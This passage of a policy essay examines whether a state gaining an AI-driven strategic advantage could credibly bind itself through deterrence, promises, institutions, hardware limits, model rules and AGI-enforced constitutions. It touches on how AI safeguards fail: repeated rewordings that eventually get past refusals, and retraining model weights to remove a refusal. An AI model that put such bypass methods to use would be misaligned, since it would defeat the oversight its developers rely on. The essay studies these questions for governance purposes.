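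Much therefore depends on how well prepared the weaker side is. Many countermeasures, such as building decoys and keeping more submarines at sea, are cheap and need no advanced AI. But they take time, and Lalwani grants that a very fast AI takeoff could change the answer. Pimpale's scenario also requires a government willing to launch a surprise nuclear attack in peacetime and accept a 5 per cent chance of losing cities. A state willing to do that already had dangerous aims, so the scenario is a better guide to what an aggressive leader might attempt than to how a benign one would change.

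Even a mistaken belief that AI could disarm a rival might be dangerous. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, summarises their worry that AI could lead to arms races, riskier nuclear postures and dangerously short response times even if deterrence survives. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world if deterrence stays intact, and that other states will take very risky steps to avoid defeat if AGI threatens to break deterrence.

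### When the brakes would hold

Deterrence mostly changes what a state can get, and only indirectly what it wants. A government that leaves a neighbour alone because the neighbour has nuclear weapons may go on wanting the neighbour's territory for decades. If AI then made those weapons useless, the government could act almost at once, because it would already have the ambition. The lag would then be very short, and the government's years of restraint would have been weak evidence of its intentions.

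Outside threats could make a leading state more ambitious. Lonergan and Jensen's case for restraint assumes that the state feels safe, and an ongoing threat to sabotage its most valuable industry would make it feel less safe. Defensive realists would then expect it to expand. Zakaria's evidence suggests the opposite, since the United States usually pulled back when it faced a real threat in the late nineteenth century. But the country was much weaker then and could not have hoped to remove most such threats by force.

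Economic incentives should restrain a leading state if its leaders care mostly about prosperity at home and can buy the chips and minerals they need on reliable terms. Sabotage by rivals could also hold the state back while its best AI depends on a few vulnerable sites and rivals can recognise a bid for dominance in time. The state would also have to be confident that nobody would attack if it made no such bid. Governments that cannot agree on what superintelligence is would struggle to meet these conditions, and the threat of sabotage would weaken as the leading state dispersed its data centres.

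Nuclear deterrence looks stronger than either, as long as rivals protect their arsenals before the leader learns to find them. But it would do little to stop the leader from dominating countries that no nuclear power would defend. Those countries' safety would depend mainly on the leader's restraint, whether that came from its interests, its domestic politics or its promises.

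## Can a benign leading state bind its later self by promises?

A government that means well could promise now to respect other countries once it is much stronger. For the promise to work, the government would need a precommitment, a step taken now that makes a later change of course difficult or impossible. Other countries would also want a credible commitment, a promise they have good reason to believe. A state can have one without the other, since it might bind itself in a way that foreigners cannot see, or convince them with a promise that nothing forces the next president to keep.

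Patell and Guest study a narrow promise of this kind. They ask how the United States could assure its rivals that, if it gained a decisive strategic advantage through AI, it would not "trample" them, meaning use the advantage to threaten their survival. They call this strategy restraint. A rival that expects to be at America's mercy might attack first, so the United States would make the promise for its own safety. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

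The government would have to make the promise, although companies build the AI. Rivals may not see much difference between the two. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became better than any human at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

A state could keep a promise not to destroy its rivals and still widen its aims a great deal. It could collect foreign bases, dictate terms of trade and decide who governs countries too weak to be its rivals. The promise is still a useful test, because a state that cannot credibly give up destroying its rivals will hardly be able to give up every other new ambition.

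### Why promises weaken as power grows

A penalty large enough to make a state keep its promises today may be trivial once the state is far stronger. A fine of $1 trillion would cost the United States about a thirtieth of its current annual output. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same fine would cost about a three-hundredth. Past good behaviour also becomes a worse guide to the future, because a state that respects its neighbours while they can hurt it has not shown how it would treat them if they couldn't.

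The type shift problem is that a state's intentions may change after it makes a promise. Political scientists call a state's hidden characteristics its "type", and their standard models assume that it never changes. Patell and Guest think it can, citing the adage that absolute power corrupts absolutely. Nobody has ever held as much power as a decisive strategic advantage would bring, so no official's record shows how he or she would use it.

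The type shift problem is a version of the realist prediction that a state's aims grow with its power. If realists are right, the windfall that makes the old penalty too small to deter a benign state also makes its leaders want more, so the two problems occur together. A shorter lag would make this worse, because the leaders who made the promise might still be in office when they started to regret it.

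### Four ways to pay for a promise

Anyone can make a promise, so rivals look for costly signals, which are actions that require a state to give something up and that either reveal what it wants or change what it will later want to do. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's classification, which sorts these signals by when the state bears the loss and whether its later conduct affects the size of that loss.

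| Signal | When the state pays | Does keeping the promise reduce the bill? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, to nothing | A public pledge that voters and allies would punish a leader for breaking |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Mobilising troops in a crisis |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Maintaining a nuclear base in an ally's territory |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, the state recovers some or all of it | A deposit that the state forfeits if it breaks the promise |

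Scholars developed most of this theory to explain threats. A state that cares little about a dispute won't want to pay to mobilise an army, so mobilising one can make a threat believable. But with promises of restraint, the state with the worst intentions may gain the most from being believed.

Suppose that being believed is worth 30 to a restrained state, because it avoids a war. An aggressive state gains the same 30, plus 100 later from dominating its rival, less a penalty of 20 for breaking its word, so being believed is worth 110 to it. The restrained state would sacrifice at most 30 up front to be believed. The aggressive state would match any such sacrifice, so rivals could not use it to tell the two apart. If a state offered to sacrifice 60, its rivals should be alarmed, because only an aggressive state would find that worthwhile.

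If AI multiplies the gain from domination by ten, from 100 to 1,000, the aggressive state would give up as much as 1,010 to be believed, while the restrained state would still give up at most 30.

Patell and Guest prove the general result for sunk costs and extend it to instalment costs. Because a state pays both kinds of cost whatever it does later, they don't reduce an aggressive state's desire to dominate. Sunk costs might help indirectly, if voters would be angrier with a leader who broke a promise after spending heavily on it.

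Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because the state loses more if it breaks its word. If the penalty in the example rises from 20 to 120, domination brings a net loss of 20, and even the aggressive state will keep its promise. Patell and Guest's condition is

V_D ≤ m

where V_D is what an aggressive state would gain from domination and m is the penalty for breaking the promise. When the condition holds, both types of state make the promise and keep it. Rivals still don't know which type they are dealing with, but they no longer need to. If V_D then rises from 100 to 1,000, a penalty of 120 stops nobody. The penalty has to grow along with the prize.

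They also found a special case in which a pledge would reveal a state's type. An aggressive state might fear its rival catching up so much that it would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused. If the penalty was large enough, only a restrained state would then make the pledge. Making the pledge would therefore reassure rivals, but refusing would lead to war.

### Who would punish a broken promise?

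The usual penalty for a leader who breaks a promise is an audience cost, a loss of standing among the people who see it broken. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. They cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, who concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. But voters who dislike a broken promise in an ordinary dispute may accept one when the reward is lasting supremacy. A government funded by AI income might also have less to fear from angry voters.

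Foreign governments usually punish a state that breaks its promises by refusing to cooperate with it later. This works only while the state needs their cooperation, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage might not. Patell and Guest think such a state would still have some reason to keep its promises, since its leaders might rather be admired for spreading prosperity than rule the world as tyrants. They doubt this would be enough by itself.

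They treat the type shift separately. Let c be what a war would cost the rival, V_B what it would lose if the leading state trampled it, and p the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. The rival will refrain from attacking only if

p ≤ c / V_B

Suppose a war would do the rival 20 units of harm and being dominated by the leading state would do it 100. The rival will then tolerate a risk of domination of up to 20 per cent before it chooses war. If each four-year presidential term brings a 10 per cent chance that the leading state turns aggressive, the combined risk is 19 per cent over two terms and 27 per cent over three. The rival would therefore hold back from war if the leading state's advantage was two terms away, but not if it was three.

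This formula applies only if the penalty is too small to deter the new leaders from breaking the promise. A penalty large enough to deter a state that has always been aggressive would also deter one that has just become aggressive. It can still fail if the new leaders value domination more than anyone expected or find a way to reduce the penalty. The type shift problem is therefore partly a form of the power shift problem, because in both cases the gain from breaking the promise outgrows the penalty.

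No state has yet had the kind of advantage Patell and Guest imagine, but states have made promises about how they would use power. Three examples show what happened when those promises became inconvenient.

### Cuba and the Teller Amendment

In April 1898, as Congress prepared to authorise war with Spain, some members feared that the United States would annex Cuba instead of freeing it, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Senator Henry Teller of Colorado proposed an amendment to prevent this. In it, the United States disclaimed any intention to exercise "sovereignty, jurisdiction, or control" over the island "except for the pacification thereof", and promised to leave Cuba to its people afterwards. President McKinley signed the resolution on 20 April.

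The United States kept the central part of its promise and never annexed Cuba. It did annex the Philippines, about which Congress had promised nothing. The same president made both decisions after the same war, so this is about as close to a controlled comparison as we can get from history. The Senate approved the Philippine treaty with only one vote to spare, and a similar pledge there might well have changed the result.

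But Congress may have made the promise because annexing Cuba was already unpopular. Teller was a friend of Cuban independence, and the Senate adopted his amendment unanimously, according to an encyclopedia entry, *The Teller Amendment*. The Guantánamo Public Memory Project mentions a suggestion that he also wanted to protect Colorado's sugar-beet industry from Cuban cane. Senators with such motives would probably have opposed annexation in 1901 even without the 1898 promise. The pledge gave them another argument, but it is hard to say how much difference that made.

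The promise not to control Cuba fared much worse. McKinley and his supporters insisted that self-rule had to wait for pacification, as Macmillan's *The Pacification of Cuba* recounts. Nobody had defined the term, so the occupying power decided when the island was pacified. American troops stayed for several years. In 1901 Secretary of War Elihu Root drafted conditions for their departure, which Senator Orville Platt attached to an army spending bill.

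The National Archives' *Platt Amendment (1903)* reproduces the conditions as they appeared in a later treaty. Cuba could not make treaties that impaired its independence or take on debts that its ordinary revenues could not repay. It had to sell or lease land for American naval stations and let the United States intervene to preserve Cuban independence and maintain a government capable of protecting "life, property, and individual liberty". Cubans reluctantly wrote these terms into their constitution, and the United States relied on them to intervene in 1906, 1912, 1917 and 1920.

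Congress presented this as the "fulfillment" of its 1898 declaration. It could argue that Cuba was sovereign and had agreed to the terms, although American troops were on the island and would leave only once Cuba had a constitution that included those terms. A promise to leave Cuba to its people had become the legal basis for a protectorate, under the same president who had signed the promise. If this was a type shift, it did not require a new president, because McKinley's government came to want more from Cuba once it held the island.

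In 1934 the United States gave up its right under the Platt Amendment to intervene in Cuba, after Cuban nationalism had grown and the amendment had been widely criticized. It kept its naval base at Guantánamo Bay, which it still uses.

### America's institutions after 1945

The most hopeful precedent comes from the years after the Second World War. Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, also uses "windfall", for the power a state gains by winning a great war. The winner can dominate the other states, leave them to their disputes, or build an order that they accept willingly. They will accept such an order only if the winner calms their fears that it will dominate or abandon them.

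Ikenberry argues that leading states have increasingly bound themselves by joining institutions that limit their own freedom, a practice he calls strategic restraint. After 1945 the United States led the creation of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods financial institutions, the NATO alliance and a security treaty with Japan. In his view, such institutions can work rather like a constitution, which makes election losers willing to accept defeat because it limits what the winners can do.

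Ikenberry's later article *Power and liberal order* (2005) describes the bargain behind the system. America's partners accepted its leadership, and in return it agreed to follow shared rules and let them influence its decisions. Foreign governments could also make their case in Washington, where power was divided and policymaking was fairly open.

Much of this arrangement lasted. NATO outlasted the Soviet threat it was built to counter. In the 1990s, when the United States was further ahead of its nearest competitor than any leading state had been for three centuries, Ikenberry found little sign that other countries were trying to form a coalition against it.

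In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller praised the book but was sceptical of its claim that institutions bind strong states. He developed the objection the following year in *Institutionalized Disagreement*, an exchange of letters with Jervis and Nau. Schweller thinks institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states". He thinks an institution with real force gets it from its strongest member, which will not use that force against itself. He argued that allies trusted the United States because they thought its intentions were benign.

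Schweller also pointed out that after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States hurried to enlarge NATO and sent troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and two wars in the Balkans, followed by Afghanistan. He asked whether this was the record of "a bound hegemon". The invasion of Iraq in 2003 strengthened his case. Zakaria recalled in 2019 that the United States sought United Nations approval for the invasion and went ahead without it when it proved difficult to get. Deudney and Ikenberry, in *Realism, Liberalism and the Iraq War*, summarise the view of realist critics, who blame the war on a lack of outside restraints that let American goals become steadily more ambitious. On that view, the institutions of 1945 lasted but did not stop the United States from becoming a more ambitious type of state.

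Robert Jervis agreed with Schweller that an institution will not stop a major power that has decided to break the rules. But he thought Schweller had overlooked how institutions influence what a state wants before it decides. Officials get used to consulting allies, and cooperation creates domestic groups that benefit from it. Institutions can also determine which weapons a state has. Jervis attributed Germany's lack of nuclear weapons largely to NATO, which had met West Germany's needs for security and status in other ways. He quoted Mikhail Suslov, a Soviet ideologue, who argued against armed intervention in Poland in 1981 because the Soviet Union had done so much work for peace that it could no longer change its position.

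If Jervis is right, institutions could slow a type shift by helping to keep leaders' aims modest, which no fine could do. But he thought that America's power and insularity let it resist much of this influence, and an AI windfall would give it more power. Institutions can also widen a state's aims. Jervis doubted that the United States would have promised to defend countries in eastern and central Europe if NATO had not already existed.

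Ikenberry's theory also depends on the leader expecting its lead to shrink. In a passage that Henry Nau quotes, Ikenberry describes the winner as "sitting on a declining power base", which it conserves by creating rules that will keep benefiting it. Suppose a leader could gain 60 by using its power freely today but only 30 a generation later, a total of 90. A rule-based order that gives it 50 in each period, or 100 in all, would be better for it. But if the leader expects AI to raise its later gain from 30 to 90, using its power freely is worth 150, and it has little reason to accept the rules. A benign leading state would therefore have to bind itself while it was still unsure how the AI race would end.

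The promise Patell and Guest have in mind is also harder to make than the one Ikenberry studied. He found that institutions bind best among democracies, and the United States made its main bargain with its allies. According to a Cato Institute critique, nostalgia for this order leaves out the violence and coercion of the same years. Many countries outside the bargain had little protection from American power, and China would be outside it too.

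In 2005 Ikenberry conceded that American dominance had made it easier for the United States to act alone. He still expected the country to return to shared rules, because ruling other countries would cost too much and because it should prepare for the rise of China and India. Both reasons would weaken if AI made ruling other countries inexpensive and the American lead permanent.

### Japan's Article 9

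In Article 9 of its 1947 constitution, Japan renounced war and promised never to maintain armed forces. It nevertheless founded the Self-Defense Forces in 1954, arguing that the constitution could not have been intended to leave the country defenceless. For decades, governments held that these forces could fight only if another country attacked Japan itself.

Shinzo Abe's government changed this reading on 1 July 2014. Its *Cabinet Decision on Development of Seamless Security Legislation* (2014) concluded that Japan could also use force after an attack on a country with which it had close relations. The attack would have to threaten Japan's survival and pose a clear danger of overturning its people's rights to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness. Japan could use only the minimum force necessary, and only if it had no other suitable way to respond. The Diet, Japan's parliament, would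 in principle have to approve the operation beforehand.

The text of Article 9 did not change. Amending it would have required two-thirds of both houses of the Diet and a majority in a referendum, whereas reinterpreting it took a cabinet meeting and then ordinary legislation. The cabinet presented the new reading as following logically from principles the government had stated in 1972. The Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research notes that the decision's title left out the term "collective self-defense", which had become a focus of opposition from the public and the junior party in Abe's coalition. DW asked who would decide whether an attack on a friendly country was a clear threat to Japan. As in Cuba, the state that made the promise would judge whether an exception applied.

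The cabinet gave three reasons: shifts in the global balance of power, rapid technological change and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It also wrote that other countries expected Japan to contribute to peace "in a way commensurate with its national capability". This comes very close to saying that a rich country's role abroad should catch up with its power.

But Japan was not a rising power in 2014. China had overtaken it economically, so Article 9 shows what happens to a promise when the state that made it feels less safe, not when that state grows stronger. The case fits defensive realism better than Zakaria's theory. It also shows that other states can stop holding a country to its promise. The United States occupied Japan when the constitution was written, but later wanted an ally that would do more. China objected to Japan's rearmament, but Japan was rearming partly because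 of China.

The limit on defence spending was weaker from the start because it was only a government policy. One cabinet adopted a ceiling of 1 per cent of national output in 1976, and another formally dropped it about ten years later. Spending stayed near 1 per cent out of habit until the 2020s. China Military Online's *Japan's surging defense spending reveals its ambition for military expansion* (2026), which is hostile to the increase, reports that the defence budget rose from 5.4 trillion yen in fiscal 2022 to 9.04 trillion in 2026, and that Japan reached its new target of 2 per cent in 2025, two years early.

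*Takaichi Administration Eyes 5-Year Defense Budget of 70 T. Yen* (2026) reports that Japan's government is considering up to 70 trillion yen for defense over the five years from fiscal 2027, compared with 43 trillion in the current plan. The government first considered about 60 trillion, but the ruling parties wanted more. Part of the increase would only make up for inflation and a weaker yen. The Jakarta Post's *Japan considers doubling defense spending over next five years* (2026) had put the likely figure at 70 to 80 trillion yen.

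Even so, Article 9 has restrained Japan for a long time. The country has not gone to war since 1945, has no nuclear weapons, and kept its narrow reading of its right to use force for 67 years. Voters and a coalition partner did more to preserve that reading than any foreign government, which is encouraging for a democracy that wants to bind itself, though less so if AI weakens voters' control over their government.

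### How governments escape without breaking their word

Congress and Abe's cabinet each avoided openly breaking a promise by keeping its wording and changing what it allowed. Barack Obama's lawyers did much the same in 2011, when they argued that bombing Libya did not amount to "hostilities". Private organisations can simply withdraw a promise, as the AI company Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development.

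Reinterpretation lowers the expected penalty because people have to agree that a state has broken its promise before they punish it. In the earlier example, a penalty of 120 was enough to deter an aggressive state from seizing a gain of 100. If a clever legal argument leaves only a 50 per cent chance that anyone will call the act a breach, the expected penalty falls to 60, which is less than the gain and no longer deters the state.

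The promises that lasted best were about acts anyone could recognise, such as annexing an island or sending an army to war. People can argue indefinitely about whether a state "controls" its neighbour or whether an attack on an ally threatens its own survival. A benign leading state would therefore do better to promise not to take particular territory or strike first than to promise moderation. It should also let somebody else decide whether it has complied, and avoid exceptions with no definition or end date, such as "pacification".

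A promise to keep all its aims fixed would fail this test badly. Foreigners cannot see a government's aims, and the government can describe almost any new commitment as a way of pursuing an old aim. Patell and Guest's promise is easier to check, since a conquered country knows that it has been conquered. But a state could still disable its rival's weapons and take control of its networks, leave its borders and government in place, and claim that the rival had survived.

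### When partial reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest admit that restraint would be very hard to make credible if rivals were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to trample them. But they argue that real governments will be much less certain. Rivals may doubt that AI can bring such an advantage at all, that the United States will be the one to get it, or that Americans would use it so brutally. Rivals may also expect to catch up within a few years, in which case a promise needs to last only until then.

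Their formula for the type shift can illustrate this reply if p is the rival's overall estimate of the chance that the leading state will trample it. Suppose the rival sees a 70 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 70 per cent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to trample others. The overall risk is about 29 per cent, and the rival will tolerate only 20. A pledge that lowers the last figure from 60 to 40 per cent brings the overall risk to just under 20 per cent, so the rival holds back. If the rival had been certain of the first two points, the same pledge would have left the risk at 40 per cent, still above its limit.

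Nuclear weapons would make a rival even more patient. If a war with the United States would do it 80 units of harm and being trampled would do it 100, it would tolerate up to an 80 per cent risk of being trampled before attacking. A modest promise could be enough to prevent an attack by a country that already had little wish to attack.

The reply is persuasive about the near future, but the uncertainty it relies on may not last. As AI improves, rivals will learn more about whether a decisive advantage is possible and who is likely to get it. If the first two estimates both rose to 95 per cent, the pledge in the example would leave a risk of 36 per cent, and the rival that tolerated only 20 per cent would no longer be reassured. The United States would then have to strengthen its promise just as its growing power made the existing penalties less effective.

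Reassuring a rival also does not bind the leader. A rival may hold back because it thinks an American advantage is unlikely, and turn out to be wrong. The promise would then have prevented a war, which is what Patell and Guest want from it, but the later American government would have no more reason to keep the promise than before. That government would also have gained its advantage without the resistance that might have checked it.

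## Could AI systems or hardware hold a state to its limits?

A penalty stops deterring a state once the state is strong enough to absorb it, and a skilled lawyer can argue that the state never broke its promise. A foreclosure guarantee would avoid both problems by removing the state's ability to break the promise. Patell and Guest describe two forms it might take. American AI systems might lack the abilities needed to overpower a rival, such as designing revolutionary weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or they might have those abilities but refuse to use them for that purpose, even if their own government asked.

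Such a guarantee would survive both the power shift and the type shift, because neither a richer treasury nor a more ambitious president would by itself change what the machines could do. But the people who build and maintain the machines can usually alter them, so the reliability of each device depends partly on who could undo it and how long that would take.

### Rules written into the models

AI developers already write model specifications, which describe how they want their models to behave, and train the models to follow them. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has promised in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. A model trained this way might help defend an ally's ports but refuse to plan the overthrow of the ally's government.

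Treaty-following AI would work similarly, except that its rules would come from a treaty, which no government can rewrite alone. But treaties have exceptions, which governments interpret broadly. The Trump administration partly justified its 2025 strikes on Iran as helping another country defend itself, and Patell and Guest point out that a government could justify overpowering a rival in the same way.

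Developers could add such rules now, and rivals could learn something about American intentions even from a rule that engineers could easily get round. But a developer could remove the rule by editing the document and retraining the model, and a government might order it to. To make removal slower and more visible, Patell and Guest propose that the government adopt a public procedure for changing specifications, audit any removal of a guarantee, and let as few people as possible use the unrestricted models. The government could still waive the procedure in an emergency.

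In 2026, however, the American government was resisting limits on its use of AI. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and tried to punish Anthropic for refusing. A president might accept limits he chose himself more readily than limits set by a supplier. But officials who fought so hard over two contract clauses would hardly welcome a model that refused their orders.

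### Four technical obstacles

To turn such a rule into a guarantee, engineers would have to make models refuse reliably, which nobody can yet do. Users keep finding ways to get models to do what their developers forbade. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. (Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.)

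A government is also harder to stop than an ordinary user, because it can keep trying. If a model refuses 99.9 per cent of forbidden requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 1,000 wordings has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one answer.

Verification is the second obstacle. Patell and Guest explain that a rival would have to believe that the American models it knew about had the limit and that the United States had no secret models without it. The methods for checking a model are immature, and the United States would not want inspectors to learn how its best systems work. An inspection might quickly go out of date, because anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) can cheaply train it to stop refusing. To rule out secret models, rivals might need to track large amounts of computing power inside the United States, which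 would also show them which data centres to attack.

A third difficulty is that some inventions work without the AI that helped create them. A model that would never plan an attack might help oceanographers design a cheap, quiet underwater drone, which the navy could use to hunt a rival's submarines. To prevent this, the limit would have to cover much of ordinary science, and the country would lose many of the benefits it wanted from AI.

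Finally, each AI system has to pass the limit on to its successor. AI already helps to build new AI, so a system with the limit would have to refuse to help build any successor without it. If each new generation had a 99 per cent chance of keeping the limit and a new one appeared every three months, the limit would have about a 67 per cent chance of lasting ten years. Human engineers could also build a successor without the limit, and without the old system's help.

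### Limits built into chips

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would build the limit into the hardware that runs the AI. In principle, a government could then have highly capable systems that lack particular dangerous abilities, and engineers who altered a model would still need chips that allowed it to run. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take "several years" to develop. Two of its main proponents have described how it could preserve a balance of power between countries, even if one would otherwise pull far ahead.

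A chip can count calculations far more easily than it can recognise a model that is good at designing weapons. Counting would become less useful as engineers learned to get more from each calculation. A model with no obvious military skills might also still do research that an army could use.

The chips' manufacturer could undo the limit by making new chips without it, and the government could keep using chips it bought earlier. The leading state's dependence on foreign chipmakers would help preserve the limit, because if factories abroad refused to supply chips without it, a later president could not quickly replace those factories. That protection would last only until the country could make advanced chips itself, which Tom Davidson thinks it could eventually do.

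### Deposits abroad and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also consider an escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and keeps it if the United States breaks its promise. If the deposit had to be returned on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to break the promise. They therefore suggest depositing something the United States could leave abroad indefinitely and still use. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and operate them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

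A deposit of fixed size would matter less as the depositor grew richer. The United States could add to the deposit as its economy grew, or deposit something that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, but a government prepared to conquer a rival would probably be willing to lose them.

It might also take the deposit back by force. If m is the value of the deposit, q the chance of recovering it and V_D the gain from domination, the deposit deters an aggressive state only if

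(1 − q) × m ≥ V_D

If domination is worth 100 and the state has a 50 per cent chance of recovering its deposit, the deposit must be worth at least 200 to deter it. If the chance is 90 per cent, the deposit must be worth at least 1,000. The host could reduce the chance of recovery by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed an attack. The United States would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same moment.

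Much of this needs no new technology, since companies already use distant data centres, but the politics are much harder. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would give up so much sovereignty today. The United States would also need a host willing to defy it after an attack but trustworthy enough not to seize the chips in an unrelated dispute.

Automatic degradation would replace the host with a machine. If sensors detected an American first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation, the system would lock or destroy important American assets, perhaps by cutting the power to military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a partly automatic penalty. If a participant reported serious non-compliance, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. But that process relied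 on governments to report the breach and apply the sanctions, whereas a degradation system would have to determine without human judgment whether a strike had taken place.

A rival could fake evidence of an American strike to make the United States disable itself. A false alarm could have the same effect. If the chance of one were 1 per cent each year, the chance of at least one within 30 years would be 26 per cent. An override would reduce that danger, but an aggressive president could use it before attacking. The government could also build new weapons and data centres outside the system. The idea has not yet been worked out in detail.

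### Weapons that can fire only in defence

In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on their use for attack. For instance, a missile might stay locked until its sensors confirmed that an enemy had struck first. Nuclear weapons already have locks, called permissive action links, that prevent anyone, including a disobedient officer, from firing them without authorisation, but these don't restrain the government that controls the codes.

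Patell and Guest set three conditions. Rivals must be able to confirm that the constraints are real and that nobody is building unconstrained replacements. The constrained weapons must also make up a large enough part of the arsenal. This last condition matters even if every shield works perfectly, because a state that can shoot down whatever its enemy fires back can attack more safely with its other weapons.

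The hardest condition to meet is that neither side can fool the sensors. The owner could fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and an enemy could hide a real attack to keep them locked. When negotiating what counts as an attack, each government would also have a reason to favour tests it secretly knew how to cheat.

A geographical limit would be simpler, since it would depend only on a weapon's location, not on who started the war. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace. Such a missile could not retaliate against that rival either, so the United States would give up part of its deterrent. Geographical limits look more suitable for conventional forces. The United States could not have taken Manila with the navy it had in 1880, and that limit lasted until Congress paid for new ships.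 A state that kept only short-range forces today would be under a similar limit until it built a new fleet, which robots might let it do much faster.

### A stronger legislature

Congress could require the president to consult it, or to get its approval, before any first strike, including one by machines that risked no American lives. This is the oldest device and the closest to being ready. Members proposed broader reforms of war powers in 2014, 2021 and 2023, but none became law. Drafters can also easily miss the important case, an attack by autonomous weapons. The 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict partly as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an autonomous attack might involve no soldiers and end within an hour.

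Covert action leaves a larger gap. The president normally has to notify the congressional intelligence committees before such an operation begins, but in extraordinary circumstances can tell only eight senior members of Congress. The president can also give no advance notice and explain why later, in "a timely fashion", which the law does not define. Patell and Guest argue that these exceptions could keep Congress uninformed indefinitely, and suggest replacing the vague phrase with a deadline. Some highly secret weapons programmes are disclosed to only a handful of people in Congress, and Patell and Guest would ban this practice for weapons that AI helped to develop. But if Congress announced such a ban, rivals might infer that the weapons were coming.

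A later Congress could repeal all of this, and a president could interpret it so loosely that it no longer binds. Frightened legislators may also look for an easier procedure, as they did to annex Hawaii in 1898. But people can correct a law, unlike the devices built into machines.

### Could AGI keep a state's aims fixed for good?

The most ambitious approach would use AGI to enforce the limits as well as store them. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed goals without losing any information, and to build institutions that pursued them competently and faithfully. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, the institution could last for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

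Human institutions drift because their founders die and successors reinterpret what they wrote. An AGI could judge new situations long after its designers were dead. Digital error correction, which uses extra information to detect and repair damaged data, could keep its contents intact, and copies in many places would protect it from local disasters.

An AGI that learned from experience might change its goals even if its data were kept intact. Finnveden and colleagues suggest regularly resetting AI systems to a tested state and consulting a fresh copy of the original about important decisions. Several copies could also vote. If each of 11 copies had an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging a question, a majority would get it wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time. Voting would not help if all the copies shared the same flaw. In the extreme case, the institution could forbid any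 line of thought that might change its goals, even if that meant halting progress in philosophy.

The argument makes three large assumptions. The first is that AGI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The second is that people solve alignment, which Finnveden and colleagues suspect is achievable with enough time and effort. The third, needed for the longest periods, is that the institution has uncontested economic and military dominance and watches others closely enough to stop them from building a rival. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that all this is feasible, and they accept that almost nobody might want an institution that its own founders could not change.

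The assumption of dominance means that a benign leading state would have to dominate the world, or persuade most of the world's powers to join it, before it could make even modest aims permanent in this way. But the limit doesn't need to last millions of years. One that lasted through ten presidential terms would be far better than most promises, and it would depend mainly on solving alignment and controlling the country's own forces.

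In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a government could use AI to enforce a constitution. It could align an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, then design its military and police robots to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI. The government would store copies of the AGI in several places and, as the enforcing systems learned and changed, reload the original AGI to check that they had kept their goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

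Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that all the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty. MacAskill thinks this would be possible in principle once researchers can read an AGI's goals from its weights. Both countries might well want such a treaty, even a temporary one, to avoid a war. A treaty would suit a benign leading state better than a constitution it enforced alone, because its rivals would have a say in the rules and also be bound by them.

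### Who would write and interpret the text?

Whoever controlled the first AGI would have a great advantage in writing its constitution. A president could define self-defence broadly, exempt covert operations or make the system loyal to the presidency. If several countries drafted the text together, it would be less likely to serve one head of state, but they might agree only on vague wording. Vague wording in the American promise to leave Cuba let the United States make the island a protectorate.

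An AGI with a record of what the drafters meant would make that kind of reinterpretation harder, but it would not settle every dispute, because drafters disagree with one another. In 1793 Madison and Hamilton argued in print over whether George Washington had the power to proclaim neutrality in a European war without Congress, and they might well have disagreed about modern questions such as drone strikes.

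Someone would also have to tell the reloaded AGI what had happened since its creation, and whoever did so could influence its ruling, much as Chinese court officials influenced emperors by choosing what they read. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes a partial remedy: brief several copies in different ways and have them discuss the case. This would counter a biased briefing, but not if the government controlled every source of information.

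Outside pressure could also lead a state to abandon its written limits. A reader of *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's Forethought summary, asked what would happen if several AI institutions with conflicting values fought one another, and suggested that natural selection might take over. A country whose machines could never strike first might lose ground to one whose machines could, and its leaders would then have a strong motive to remove the limit.

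### Fixing aims without fixing mistakes

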